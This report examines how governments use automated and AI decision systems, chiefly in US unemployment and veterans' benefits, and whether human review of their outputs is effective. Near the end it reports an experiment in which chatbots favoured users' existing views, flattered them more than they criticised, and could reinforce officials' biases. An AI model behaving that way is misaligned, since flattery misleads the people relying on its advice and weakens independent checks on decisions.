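# Government reliance on AI and the shift from human-supervised to autonomous, opaque systems

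## Government decisions, AI systems and degrees of automation

Governments make very large numbers of decisions about people, such as who receives unemployment pay, which licence applications succeed and whose payments look suspicious enough to investigate. Officials now do much of this work with software. An automated decision system is software that makes, or substantially shapes, an official decision about a person or an organisation. It need not use artificial intelligence (AI). In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, counts programs that run on fixed rules as automated decision systems, along with those that use AI.

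Unlike a company, a government exercises legal power. When it refuses a benefit or a licence, the refusal binds the applicant, who cannot go to another provider.

### One claim from start to finish

A claim for unemployment benefit in a US state, for example, begins at intake, when a worker who has lost her job fills in a form. The agency then gathers evidence, such as wage records and her former employer's account of why she left. An official called an adjudicator assesses whether she earned enough to qualify and lost the job through no fault of her own, and then decides the claim. The agency sends her a notice of the outcome, which she can appeal.

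Agencies can use software at any of these stages. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues) lists nine ways to use it on an unemployment claim and ranks them by how much they are likely to influence the outcome. Collecting documents into one file has the least influence, followed by turning scanned pages into text, summarising or translating documents, checking draft decisions for errors, grouping similar cases to set the order in which adjudicators take them, and answering claimants' common questions through a chatbot. The three most influential uses are flagging a claim as suspected fraud, proposing a preliminary decision, and deciding the claim with no official involved.

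New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model to streamline how applicants submit information when they start an unemployment claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). AI can save more time at the evidence stage. Paul Shute, who formerly directed benefits automation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told The War Horse that gathering and interpreting evidence, and then getting a decision to the veteran, took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. Making the decision is one of the quickest parts. VA's tools therefore collect medical records, organise evidence and route claims to staff, according to an official's testimony to a House committee, reported by MeriTalk.

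Martin and colleagues conclude from their list that scrutiny should increase with a tool's autonomy, and that requiring the same safeguards for text recognition as for automatic denial will block harmless improvements. That seems right for most of the list, but a tool low on it can still do serious harm. Axios notes that a small discrepancy, such as slightly different income figures on two applications, can remove people from programmes they qualify for. A text-recognition tool that misreads one digit of a wage record could create such a discrepancy.

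The notice deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a claimant who does not know what evidence the agency used or why it reached its decision has little basis for an appeal. Contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected, therefore starts with the notice. On appeal, the reviewing official can use document search and drafting tools much as the adjudicator did.

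### Four kinds of system

How software produces its output matters as much as the stage of a claim at which it is used. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) distinguish between types of system only where the technical difference affects something the public expects of government, such as an explanation, equal treatment or an official who can answer for the result. Two of their five classes are statistical models, so the five can be grouped into four broad kinds: written rules, statistical models, large language models and AI agents.

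With written rules, a programmer turns the law into tests and the computer applies them. For the unemployment claim, a much simplified version would be:

*eligible = (wages in the qualifying period ≥ threshold) AND (reason for leaving is on the accepted list)*

Rystrøm and colleagues call these hand-coded systems and cite the benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples. Someone with access to the code can trace why a claim failed. But such a system can still have thousands of interlocking rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind, and it can still be unfair. A rule that denies benefits after six continuous months without work looks neutral but may disadvantage women who took maternity leave.

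A statistical model learns its rule from past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect using logistic regression, which multiplies each recorded factor by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a risk estimate. The weights come from historical records, but an auditor can read them, and the typology classes such models as "glass-box". Deep neural networks and random forests (large sets of decision trees whose results the software combines) also learn from past cases, but the typology classes them as "black-box". Their logic is too complex even for experts to inspect, so auditors have to feed in test cases and study the outputs. Either kind of model could use earlier investigations to estimate the chance that an unemployment claim is fraudulent, and could reproduce any bias in those investigations.

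A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text on a huge, general collection of writing. An outside company usually trains the model, and the agency adapts it to its own purpose, often with plain-language instructions. This makes the model easy to adopt, but it also makes local testing easy to skip. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. An LLM can also produce a fluent reason for any answer, with no guarantee that the reason reflects how it reached that answer.

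An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) contrasts agents with earlier generative tools, which mainly respond to prompts. On the unemployment claim, an agent might write to the employer for a missing record, read the reply, update the file and start the payment. Estonia is moving in this direction with Bürokratt, a government chatbot that began with hand-coded rules and is gaining an LLM that queries public databases. The official in charge of such a system has to monitor a process while it runs instead of checking an answer.

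Much of the research on AI in government does not clearly distinguish between these kinds of system. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025, and in 50 of them (55%) they could not tell with certainty which kind the research concerned. In 31%, the motivation drew on a different kind of system from the one studied, in a way that affected the argument, and 41% made at least one claim broader than the evidence supported. Where the kind was clear, black-box models were the most common, with 19 papers. Eleven papers covered general-purpose systems, which include LLMs, and none covered agents.

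This is why they warn against extending black-box findings to everything called AI. The black-box model in this literature is typically one that an agency trained on its own data for a single purpose, and it outputs a number or a yes or no. The common claim that an agency needs large volumes of good data before it can adopt AI is true of an agency training its own fraud model but false of one that buys access to an LLM. Experiments on how readily officials accept a risk score may not carry over to LLMs either, because a persuasive paragraph may sway officials more than a number does. Opacity and bias from training data, which some authors present as universal problems of AI, do not arise in the same way in systems that follow written rules.

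The review chose papers by citations, which favours older work and may partly explain the absence of agents. The error rates are, if anything, too low, because the second reviewer of each paper could remove a criticism but not add one.

### Degrees of automation

The same model can sit in front of an official or act without one. The table sets out four arrangements for the unemployment claim.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the official does |
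|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Assembles the wage records, shows that earnings exceed the threshold, perhaps recommends approval | Weighs the material and decides |
| Human in the loop | Prepares a complete decision | Must approve it before it takes effect |
| Human on the loop | Issues decisions and starts payments | Monitors the system and can intervene |
| Fully automated decision | Issues the decision and the notice | Does not consider the case before the decision takes effect |

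"Human on the loop" describes how a system is supervised, while "fully automated" describes how an individual case was decided, so both can apply at once. If a supervisor monitors 500 awards a day and opens ten of the files, the other 490 people have received fully automated decisions even though a human was on the loop.

Some writers use these terms more loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute, in *Humans in the loop*, apply that phrase to any design that integrates human oversight, intervention and collaboration, which could cover every row of the table except the last. An agency's claim to keep "a human in the loop" therefore means little until the agency explains whether that person must approve each decision.

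A required approval does not prove that anyone exercised judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. The EDPS argues that when an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". Under similar European data protection guidance, quoted in the Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

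### Autonomy and opacity are separate

Autonomy and opacity are separate properties, though people often speak of "autonomous, black-box AI" as if they went together. Autonomy describes how much a system does without an official, while opacity concerns whether anyone can follow what it did. In the wide sense of the term, a black box is any system where the people who use it, review it or are subject to it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Even simple rules can therefore become a black box if an agency keeps them secret.

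VA uses software with human-readable rules that can grant claims for one benefit without an official taking part. The benefit is a monthly payment to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. The software extracts data from scanned documents, such as the death certificate and the application, and applies rules that VA staff wrote. If a claim meets all the rules, the software grants it, authorises the payment and generates the letter. Claims it cannot grant go to staff. The department's inspector general estimated in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) that about 8,100 automated decisions granted the benefit between September 2023 and August 2024.

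Although the rules were readable, the decisions were not well explained. VA OIG found that the available evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. Most decisions listed the death certificate as the only evidence. An estimated 7,000 or more notices left out the findings in the survivor's favour, which the law requires VA to state and which bind it in later reviews. At least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, worth $2.7 million or more.

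VA's plans for disability compensation, a different benefit, show the opposite pairing, an opaque model that only advises. The chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, testified in July that the department is exploring generative AI for document intake, classification and preliminary adjudication. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) calls such systems largely "black boxes" because even their designers may not fully understand how they generate outputs. But a VA official assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, according to U.S. Medicine's report of the testimony. The model will therefore only advise if VA adopts the technology and keeps to that assurance.

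A fraud model already uses the same division of labour. It flags suspicious changes to the bank details for veterans' payments and refers them to investigators. Thomas does not specify the model's technique, and it may be easier to interpret than an LLM. By VA's figures, only one or two changes in 1,000 are fraudulent. At that rate, a model that wrongly flagged 1% of honest changes would raise about ten false alarms for every one or two real thefts, which is a good reason to have a person check flagged changes before anything happens to the payment.

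Human oversight and transparency are separate properties, and improving one does not improve the other. An LLM is no easier to understand when an official signs off its proposal, and publishing the survivors' benefit rules would not put an official back into the decision.

### Use, reliance and dependence

It also matters what would happen if the agency switched the system off. An agency *uses* a system when the software does some of the work. It *relies* on the system once it ordinarily runs the service on the assumption that the software will be available. *Dependence* is reliance that the government could not end without the service failing.

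VA relies on its software for survivors' claims, but the evidence does not show dependence. Staff in Philadelphia still process the claims that the rules cannot grant, so VA has people who know how to process claims manually. Whether they could also process the automated claims would depend on how many staff VA had kept.

Spare capacity of this kind can vanish quickly. Martin and colleagues recount that US states paid 97% of unemployment claims on time before the pandemic, but fewer than 60% when applications surged. If an office had already let its adjudicators go, withdrawing its software could cause a similar collapse even without a surge. Staff skill matters as well as staff numbers, and Martin and colleagues favour an arrangement called "human alongside the loop", in which staff regularly check a random sample of the system's outputs. These checks expose errors and keep people in the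 agency who can still do the task.

An agency can depend on a supplier as well as on software. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that many general-purpose models need specialised hardware, so agencies use them through cloud services and have limited control over how the models behave. Such an agency might keep all its adjudicators and still be unable to run, repair or replace the model by itself.

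## What AI does in government today and what officials still do

Nearly every government in the wealthy world now uses AI, most often for its own paperwork. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 35 of 36 member countries surveyed used AI in at least one of four areas of government work.

| Area of work | Countries using AI, 2023 survey | Countries using AI, 2025 survey |
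|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 23 of 33 (70%) | 31 of 36 (86%) |
| Public services | 22 of 33 (67%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 11 of 33 (33%) | 13 of 36 (36%) |
| Oversight and accountability | Not measured | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Internal processes include classifying documents. Oversight and accountability means checks on the government itself, such as searching public contracts for signs of fraud.

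The 2025 survey covers January 2023 to December 2024, so it misses nearly two years of growth, and neither the United States nor Germany took part. The percentages are shares of governments, not of government work, so a country with one small system counts the same as one with hundreds. Three countries (Greece, Slovakia and Switzerland) are in the 2025 figures but not the 2023 ones, and the small rise in policymaking could come entirely from them. They cannot explain all of the rise in internal processes, because at least five of the eight additional countries were in both surveys.

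The OECD attributes the gap between areas partly to administrative tasks tending to be structured and repetitive, whereas policymaking and oversight involve judgements that people are more likely to dispute and often need data from many sources. Countries are similarly cautious with generative AI. Its most common use, in 20 of the 36, is helping staff to draft, search for information or answer questions.

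### Counting AI in the US government

The US government publishes a list of its AI "use cases", the specific purposes for which federal agencies develop, buy or use AI. Agencies report them each year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. The 2025 list contains 3,611 use cases, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of those.

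Many of the 3,611 entries are not in daily use, because agencies must also list systems that are in development, on trial or recently retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of the entries with a known stage were in development or on trial. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 9% had been retired. That leaves roughly a third in routine operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a higher figure, 1,818, but it includes trials.

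Reports of the growth since 2024 also differ. Government Executive puts it at 105% and FedScoop at nearly 70%. Both use the same total for 2025 but compare it with different totals for 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) first showed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on 17 December, the day after submissions were due. The departments of Justice, Transportation and Education were missing, and OMB was still adding late submissions. The later total was about 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, as reported by Smith (2026), in *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The two calculations are:

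*3,611 ÷ 1,757 ≈ 2.06, an increase of about 105%*

*3,611 ÷ 2,133 ≈ 1.69, an increase of about 69%*

The lower figure is the better one, since the first count left out whole departments. Justice alone reported 314 uses in 2025.

Even the 69% increase overstates agencies' adoption of new AI. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that there had been no major change in its actual use. NASA had started to include previously unreported research and development projects. Without NASA in either year, the increase is about 51%. Brookings concludes that the overall growth reflects both clearer reporting rules and a real expansion.

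The list also leaves a lot out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic and applied research. It also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code, because listing every instance of off-the-shelf software would be impracticable. Agencies must still list any high-impact use individually. So the total may barely change when thousands of officials ask a chatbot to draft or summarise something, even though this may be the most widespread use of AI in government. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three-quarters of the main federal agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot in 2025.

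The high-impact total depends on how agencies interpret "principal basis". The Biden administration's equivalent category was broader, covering AI that controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome. The label matters because agencies had until April 2026 to apply minimum safeguards to high-impact uses or stop them. Agencies decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings researcher who analysed the list, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, objected that AI usually informs a person within a larger process, so it can be very hard to tell whether it is the principal basis. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

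Friedler's objection is strong, because almost any agency that keeps an official in the process can claim that the official is the principal basis for the decision. So far, though, the new wording seems to have changed the labels of relatively few systems. Of the uses in the old category that Brookings could match between the two years, 175 (85%) kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement.

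These totals don't measure how AI and officials divide the work. In four common arrangements, AI sorts cases for investigators, prepares evidence for a decision, answers the public, or drafts documents.

### Sorting cases for investigators

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US public health insurance programme for older people, processes 4 million to 5 million claims a day. It has roughly 500 fraud investigators, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. If they read every claim, each investigator would have to read 8,000 to 10,000 a day.

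Software therefore screens claims from doctors and hospitals first, with about 250 models running each day to flag suspicious billing patterns. Staff use the results to work out where the risk is greatest. The highest-risk cases go to what CMS calls its fraud "war room", where investigators, lawyers and staff from the inspector general's office can spend hours on them.

Officials judge what a pattern means. A clinic that bills unusually often for an expensive treatment may be cheating, or it may specialise in very sick patients. But the models largely determine which cases officials review, so a fraud that no model flags may never reach an investigator unless someone reports it.

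The published results are financial. FedTech reports a return of $14 for every $1 spent on fraud prevention in fiscal year 2024, and savings of nearly $2 billion in the war room's first year. The first figure covers all fraud prevention, so it does not show how much the models contributed. Neither figure shows how many honest doctors the models flagged or how investigations affected them.

Brazil similarly uses a system called Alice to look for fraud, errors and waste in public purchasing. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits, or about one for every 940 purchases, according to the OECD. The contracts involved were worth the equivalent of €4.15 billion, and the time to process an audit fell from 400 days to 8. These figures do not include how many of the 203 audits found wrongdoing, or how much wrongdoing Alice missed. Auditing a random sample of the purchases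 that Alice did not flag would estimate how much it missed.

### Preparing evidence for a decision

At VA, software assembles the file for a disability claim, and an official decides the claim. FedScoop reported from a House hearing that about 80% of the 600,000 claims pending this summer were in the evidence-gathering phase. VA's main tool for this phase, Automated Decision Support (ADS), uses machine learning to retrieve information.

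The law presumes that some illnesses are connected to military service in certain places. A Navy veteran who files a claim for one of these illnesses does not have to prove what caused it, but VA must establish that she served in the right place at the right time. ADS finds her dates of service, checks whether she was within 12 nautical miles of the relevant area, and shows a claims processor which requirements the evidence satisfies. Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, described these steps to a House committee and said that the tool makes no decisions and cannot deny a claim.

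The processor can look for evidence the tool did not find, and then decides the claim. If VA accepts that the illness is connected to her service, it also assigns a disability rating, which determines how much she receives.

Searching for missing evidence is an important part of the processor's job. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined an automated summary sheet that VA used for the same purpose, and stressed that staff still had a duty to search for and review relevant evidence themselves. A summary makes that duty easy to neglect because it draws attention to the records the software found rather than to any that are missing.

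Devlin told the committee in April that VA's average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 days, a drop of 42%. ADS probably helped, given how much of the wait is for evidence. But comparing averages from before and after cannot separate its effect from changes in staffing, procedures or the mix of claims. VA was also recovering from a surge in claims that followed the pandemic and the 2022 PACT Act, which extended benefits to more veterans exposed to toxic substances.

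Whether quality has kept up is in dispute. Devlin gave an accuracy rate of over 94%, the highest in two years. Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that this was the rate per issue, and that the rate per claim was 83.31%. A claim can contain several issues, such as a knee injury, hearing loss and high blood pressure, and one mistake makes the whole claim count as wrong. If errors were independent of each other, a claim with *n* issues would be fully correct with probability:

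*claim accuracy = (issue accuracy)ⁿ*

For a claim with three issues, 0.94³ is about 0.83, so the two rates are compatible. VA told the committee that it prefers the issue rate because it shows where mistakes occur. The claim rate is closer to what matters to a veteran, and it means that about one claim in six contains at least one error. VA processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, according to GovCIO's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* (2026). If the same rate applied to all of them, about 500,000 would contain an error.

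Neither rate shows whether ADS makes errors more or less likely, which would require comparing similar claims processed with and without it. Critics have offered even weaker evidence. Representative Maxine Dexter said that veterans' advocates in her district had the impression that errors were increasing. She also submitted one decision that cited Google on a veteran's employability and appeared to contain AI-generated text, which is worrying but does not establish a trend.

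VA says an employee decides every disability claim, but this assurance does not cover survivors' claims, some of which software grants by itself. The PACT Act required VA to give Congress a plan explaining, among other things, how it would avoid end-to-end automation and keep claims processors making the decisions. VA OIG found that neither the plan nor its 2024 supplement disclosed these automated grants.

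### Answering the public

Governments also use AI to deal with people directly. Iceland's central government website has a chatbot called Askur that provides information and helps people use online services. According to the OECD, Askur handles 90% of citizens' correspondence and has significantly reduced calls and emails to service centres.

Staff presumably deal with most of the remaining 10%. If the chatbot takes the simple questions, these will tend to be the harder ones, such as those from a family whose situation does not fit the standard form. Officials also produce the information that chatbots rely on. Portugal, for example, used more than 2,000 standardised factsheets to train the chatbot on its public services website. If a rule changes and nobody updates the factsheet, the chatbot may repeat the old rule to everyone who asks.

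The 90% figure measures how much correspondence Askur handles, not whether its answers are right. A person who believes a wrong answer may never contact a service centre, so bad advice can reduce calls just as good advice does. New York's MyCity chatbot could have scored well on this measure despite its wrong advice about tips. A better test would be to check a sample of answers against the law and find out whether people got what they came for.

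A chatbot's answer can have similar effects to an official decision, even though it usually isn't one. If a chatbot tells someone that she does not qualify for a benefit, she may not apply, and then she has no refusal to appeal. Government Executive reports that VA lists a voice bot for its call centres among its high-impact uses, which suggests that at least one agency takes this risk seriously.

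### Drafting documents and rules

South Korea uses AI to write requests for proposals, the documents in which a government describes what it wants to buy and invites companies to bid. An official starts with an agency need, such as a new records system, and can consult data from past purchases. The country's e-RFP Assistance System, which combines generative AI with other kinds of AI, drafts the document and helps ensure it complies with procurement regulations. The official remains responsible for what the agency buys and on what terms.

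According to the OECD, the system has reduced preparation time by 70%, and 99.9% of its output complies with procurement regulations. The OECD does not give the compliance rate for documents that officials wrote themselves, so the improvement in compliance could be large or tiny. A document can follow every regulation and still describe the wrong product, or set requirements that only one company can meet. The number of bidders, the price and how well the purchase worked would show whether the drafts were good.

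Governments also use AI on documents closer to lawmaking. In the OECD survey, 13 of 36 countries used generative AI to draft or help create policy documents, and 15 used it to produce reports or summaries that inform decisions. The UK's research assistant, Parlex, searches and analyses what members of parliament have said in debates, questions and committee hearings. Civil servants can use it to anticipate objections and refine a policy before ministers introduce it.

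The official's contribution is hardest to see from outside when AI drafts policy documents. A policy document contains many small choices, such as who qualifies for an exemption or which objection deserves a reply. An official who writes the first draft has to make those choices, while one who edits an AI draft may only notice the ones that look wrong. The finished text may look the same either way. US agencies may report some AI uses collectively, including first drafts, so the federal list does not show how many policy documents began as a chatbot's output.

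### How rarely governments evaluate the benefits

Few governments have studied whether their AI systems produce the expected benefits. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey (28%) reported any study of the financial or other impact of AI uses in government, even though the question included forecasts as well as evaluations after the fact. Only six had measured the impact across the whole government.

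Yet half of the countries said they base decisions about adopting AI on evidence of potential efficiency or cost savings. At least eight of them must therefore be relying on such evidence without having reported any impact study of their own. They may be using results from other governments or claims from suppliers. The OECD questions whether the evidence is robust, and whether expectations and pressure are driving adoption more than demonstrated value.

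When governments do have figures on AI's benefits, they often rely on users' own estimates. VA's internal chatbot has more than 95,000 users, who report saving two to three hours a week, according to FedTech. If every user saved that much, the total would be at least 190,000 hours a week, equal to the working time of about 4,750 full-time staff. But people are not always good at estimating how long a task would have taken without help, and the figure leaves out any time colleagues spend correcting the results. Australia and the UK have gone further by formally assessing government-wide trials of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which gave early evidence on productivity and on what staff thought of the tool.

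VA plans to extend ADS to more conditions and types of claim, its press secretary told Nextgov/FCW, according to Government Executive. The expansion will soon give VA a good opportunity to test the tool properly. If randomly chosen offices received the extended version a few months before the others, VA could compare waiting times, error rates and successful appeals on similar claims.

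## What human oversight requires and whether it works

VA says an employee decides every disability claim. This protects veterans only if the employee would notice when the software is wrong. Oversight is effective when the reviewer has the information, skill, time, authority and incentive to reach a different answer than the software. An agency can keep its approval step even when any one of these is missing.

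Policymakers tend to ask for less than effective oversight requires. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals on how people should oversee these algorithms. Seven of them call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term. They suggest that reviewers must be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant evidence themselves, but not that reviewers need the time and incentive to do so.

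### Approval without oversight

Suppose the software recommends denying a worker's unemployment claim because she resigned. She resigned only after her employer cut her hours to almost nothing, which her state accepts as a good reason for leaving. The recommendation is wrong, and an official must approve it before the claim is denied.

If the official's screen shows only the recommendation and the words "employee resigned", everything he sees supports a denial. Reading it more carefully won't help, because he needs the worker's own account.

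Even with the full file, the reviewer needs to know the rule about reduced hours and have some sense of where the software goes wrong. Checking a decision can be harder than making it. As Green points out, agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Police officers in London who oversaw a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were.

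Reviewers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 13 professionals from banking and human resources. The participants were concerned that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. An official who gets no such feedback could review claims for years without improving.

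Authority is the condition most likely to be met formally, since officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm. But some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override. These requirements may prevent careless overrides, though they also make it more work to disagree with the software than to agree with it.

Even without such a rule, officials may have little reason to disagree. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An unemployment office that judges staff by how many claims they close would create similar pressure.

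The public sector lead at SAP Africa, a software supplier, acknowledged in Business Day that a reviewer can technically satisfy a requirement for human oversight while lacking the authority, information, context or time to challenge the output. Of these, time is the easiest for outsiders to check.

### How accurate a review has to be

Take an illustrative agency whose software produces 1,000 decisions a day for ten officials to approve. Each official has six hours for the work:

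*10 reviewers × 6 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 cases = 3.6 minutes per case*

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. The reviewers correct 40% of those, but they also wrongly overturn 2% of the 950 that were right:

*errors after review = (50 × 0.60) + (950 × 0.02) = 30 + 19 = 49*

Sixty hours of review has reduced the number of errors by one. The reviewers correct 40% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly override 2% of the correct ones. Because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, the mistaken overrides cancel out nearly all the corrections. At that override rate, the reviewers must correct more than 38% of the wrong outputs to reduce the total number of errors.

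If they corrected 80% instead, with everything else the same, errors would fall to 29. The table changes one number at a time and rounds to whole cases.

| Change to the example | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Reviewers correct 80% of wrong outputs | 50 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| Reviewers overturn only 0.5% of right outputs | 50 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
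| Software gets 200 cases wrong | 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| Software gets 10 cases wrong | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

In the last two rows, the same officials remove 64 errors from a bad system but add 16 to a good one, so the value of a review depends on the software as well as the reviewers. An agency that improves its software without changing its review process may therefore end up with reviewers who add more errors than they remove.

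An agency can choose which cases people review, though it can't simply choose a higher correction rate. Suppose it could pick out the 100 cases most likely to be wrong, and these contained 30 of the 50 errors. Reviewers would have 36 minutes for each case. Even if the extra time made them no more accurate, they would correct 12 errors and introduce one or two, leaving about 39 in total. But the other 900 decisions, including 20 wrong ones, would take effect without human review.

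These totals count all errors equally, though some are more serious than others. If the 20 corrected errors had each cost a family its whole income, and the 19 new ones each made a payment a few dollars too high or low, the review would be well worth sixty hours.

The example also shows that an override rate is a poor measure of review quality, although Green notes that regulators treat too much agreement with the software as a warning sign. In the first row of the table, reviewers overturn 39 outputs in 1,000, and almost half of those overrides are mistakes. An inspector who saw only the override rate could not tell this, and a target for more overrides might just produce more mistakes. The agency could measure how often reviewers catch errors and how often they overturn correct outputs by including cases whose correct outcome it already knows.

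### How people use a machine's advice

Researchers have studied automation bias for decades. The bias includes both following a system's wrong advice and failing to act because the system raised no alert. Green cites studies in which it persisted after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. In more recent experiments, however, participants did not simply defer to the system.

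Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias.

A second experiment repeated the test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

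The first result shows only that people did not trust a machine more than a human expert. They could still have trusted both too much, and a reviewer who trusts the software too much will miss its errors.

Dutch police officers were also more likely to trust and follow recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found this in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), a 2 × 2 experiment using a realistic mock system for predictive policing. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on officers' trust.

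This result is encouraging where officers have good judgement, because they will tend to reject faulty advice. But biased officers will tend to reject sound advice, so a fair system cannot be relied on to correct them. The result also suggests that explaining a system's advice may do less for oversight than many policymakers hope. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong or the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

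#### The European Commission's experiment

Gaudeul and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They first asked 528 "applicants" in Italy and Germany to add up sets of numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a loan's proceeds to return to a lender. They then trained models to predict which applicants would do well.

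Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. HR staff earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had returned more money. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

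The professionals paid little attention to either model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout.

The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. When deciding alone, they favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair model, while the generic model led them to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That describes the average participant well, but people who ignore most of a system's advice can evidently still absorb some of its bias.

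They also conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. Their regressions support this less strongly than the police experiment does. A participant's stated preferences affected the choice by about the same amount with the fair model, the generic model or no model, so the advice did not amplify the professionals' existing biases.

EU Policy Lab (2025), a team within the Commission, concludes from the results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first claim follows from the experiment. But the participants were private-sector professionals choosing between strangers based on six characteristics, and discrimination is a pattern across many decisions that is hard to see in any one of them. A misread wage record is a different sort of error, which an official with the original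 document might easily catch.

#### Advice from language models

All of these experiments used predictions, grades or recommendations, but an LLM can also argue. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 participants each did ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with someone else. Participants had no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

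Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it. It was also more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all 30 tasks. These figures measure what the chatbot wrote, not what people decided.

If the same thing happens in casework, it could make selective adherence worse. When a risk score differs from an official's judgment, the disagreement is at least visible. But an official who tells a chatbot that a claim looks fraudulent may get a list of reasons to think so, and then believe he has checked his view against an independent source. The danger is smaller if the software produces its analysis before the official reveals an opinion.

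People can also skip the reading. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises research on 77 people who solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips using an LLM into which researchers had inserted plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, skipped understanding the task, and accepted false information even after hesitating over it. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully and searched the material in more detail.

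Neither experiment involved official casework, but an agency could look for copying in its own records. If most of an official's decision letters match the drafts word for word, the agency has reason to ask how closely the official is reading the files.

### Green's argument against relying on oversight

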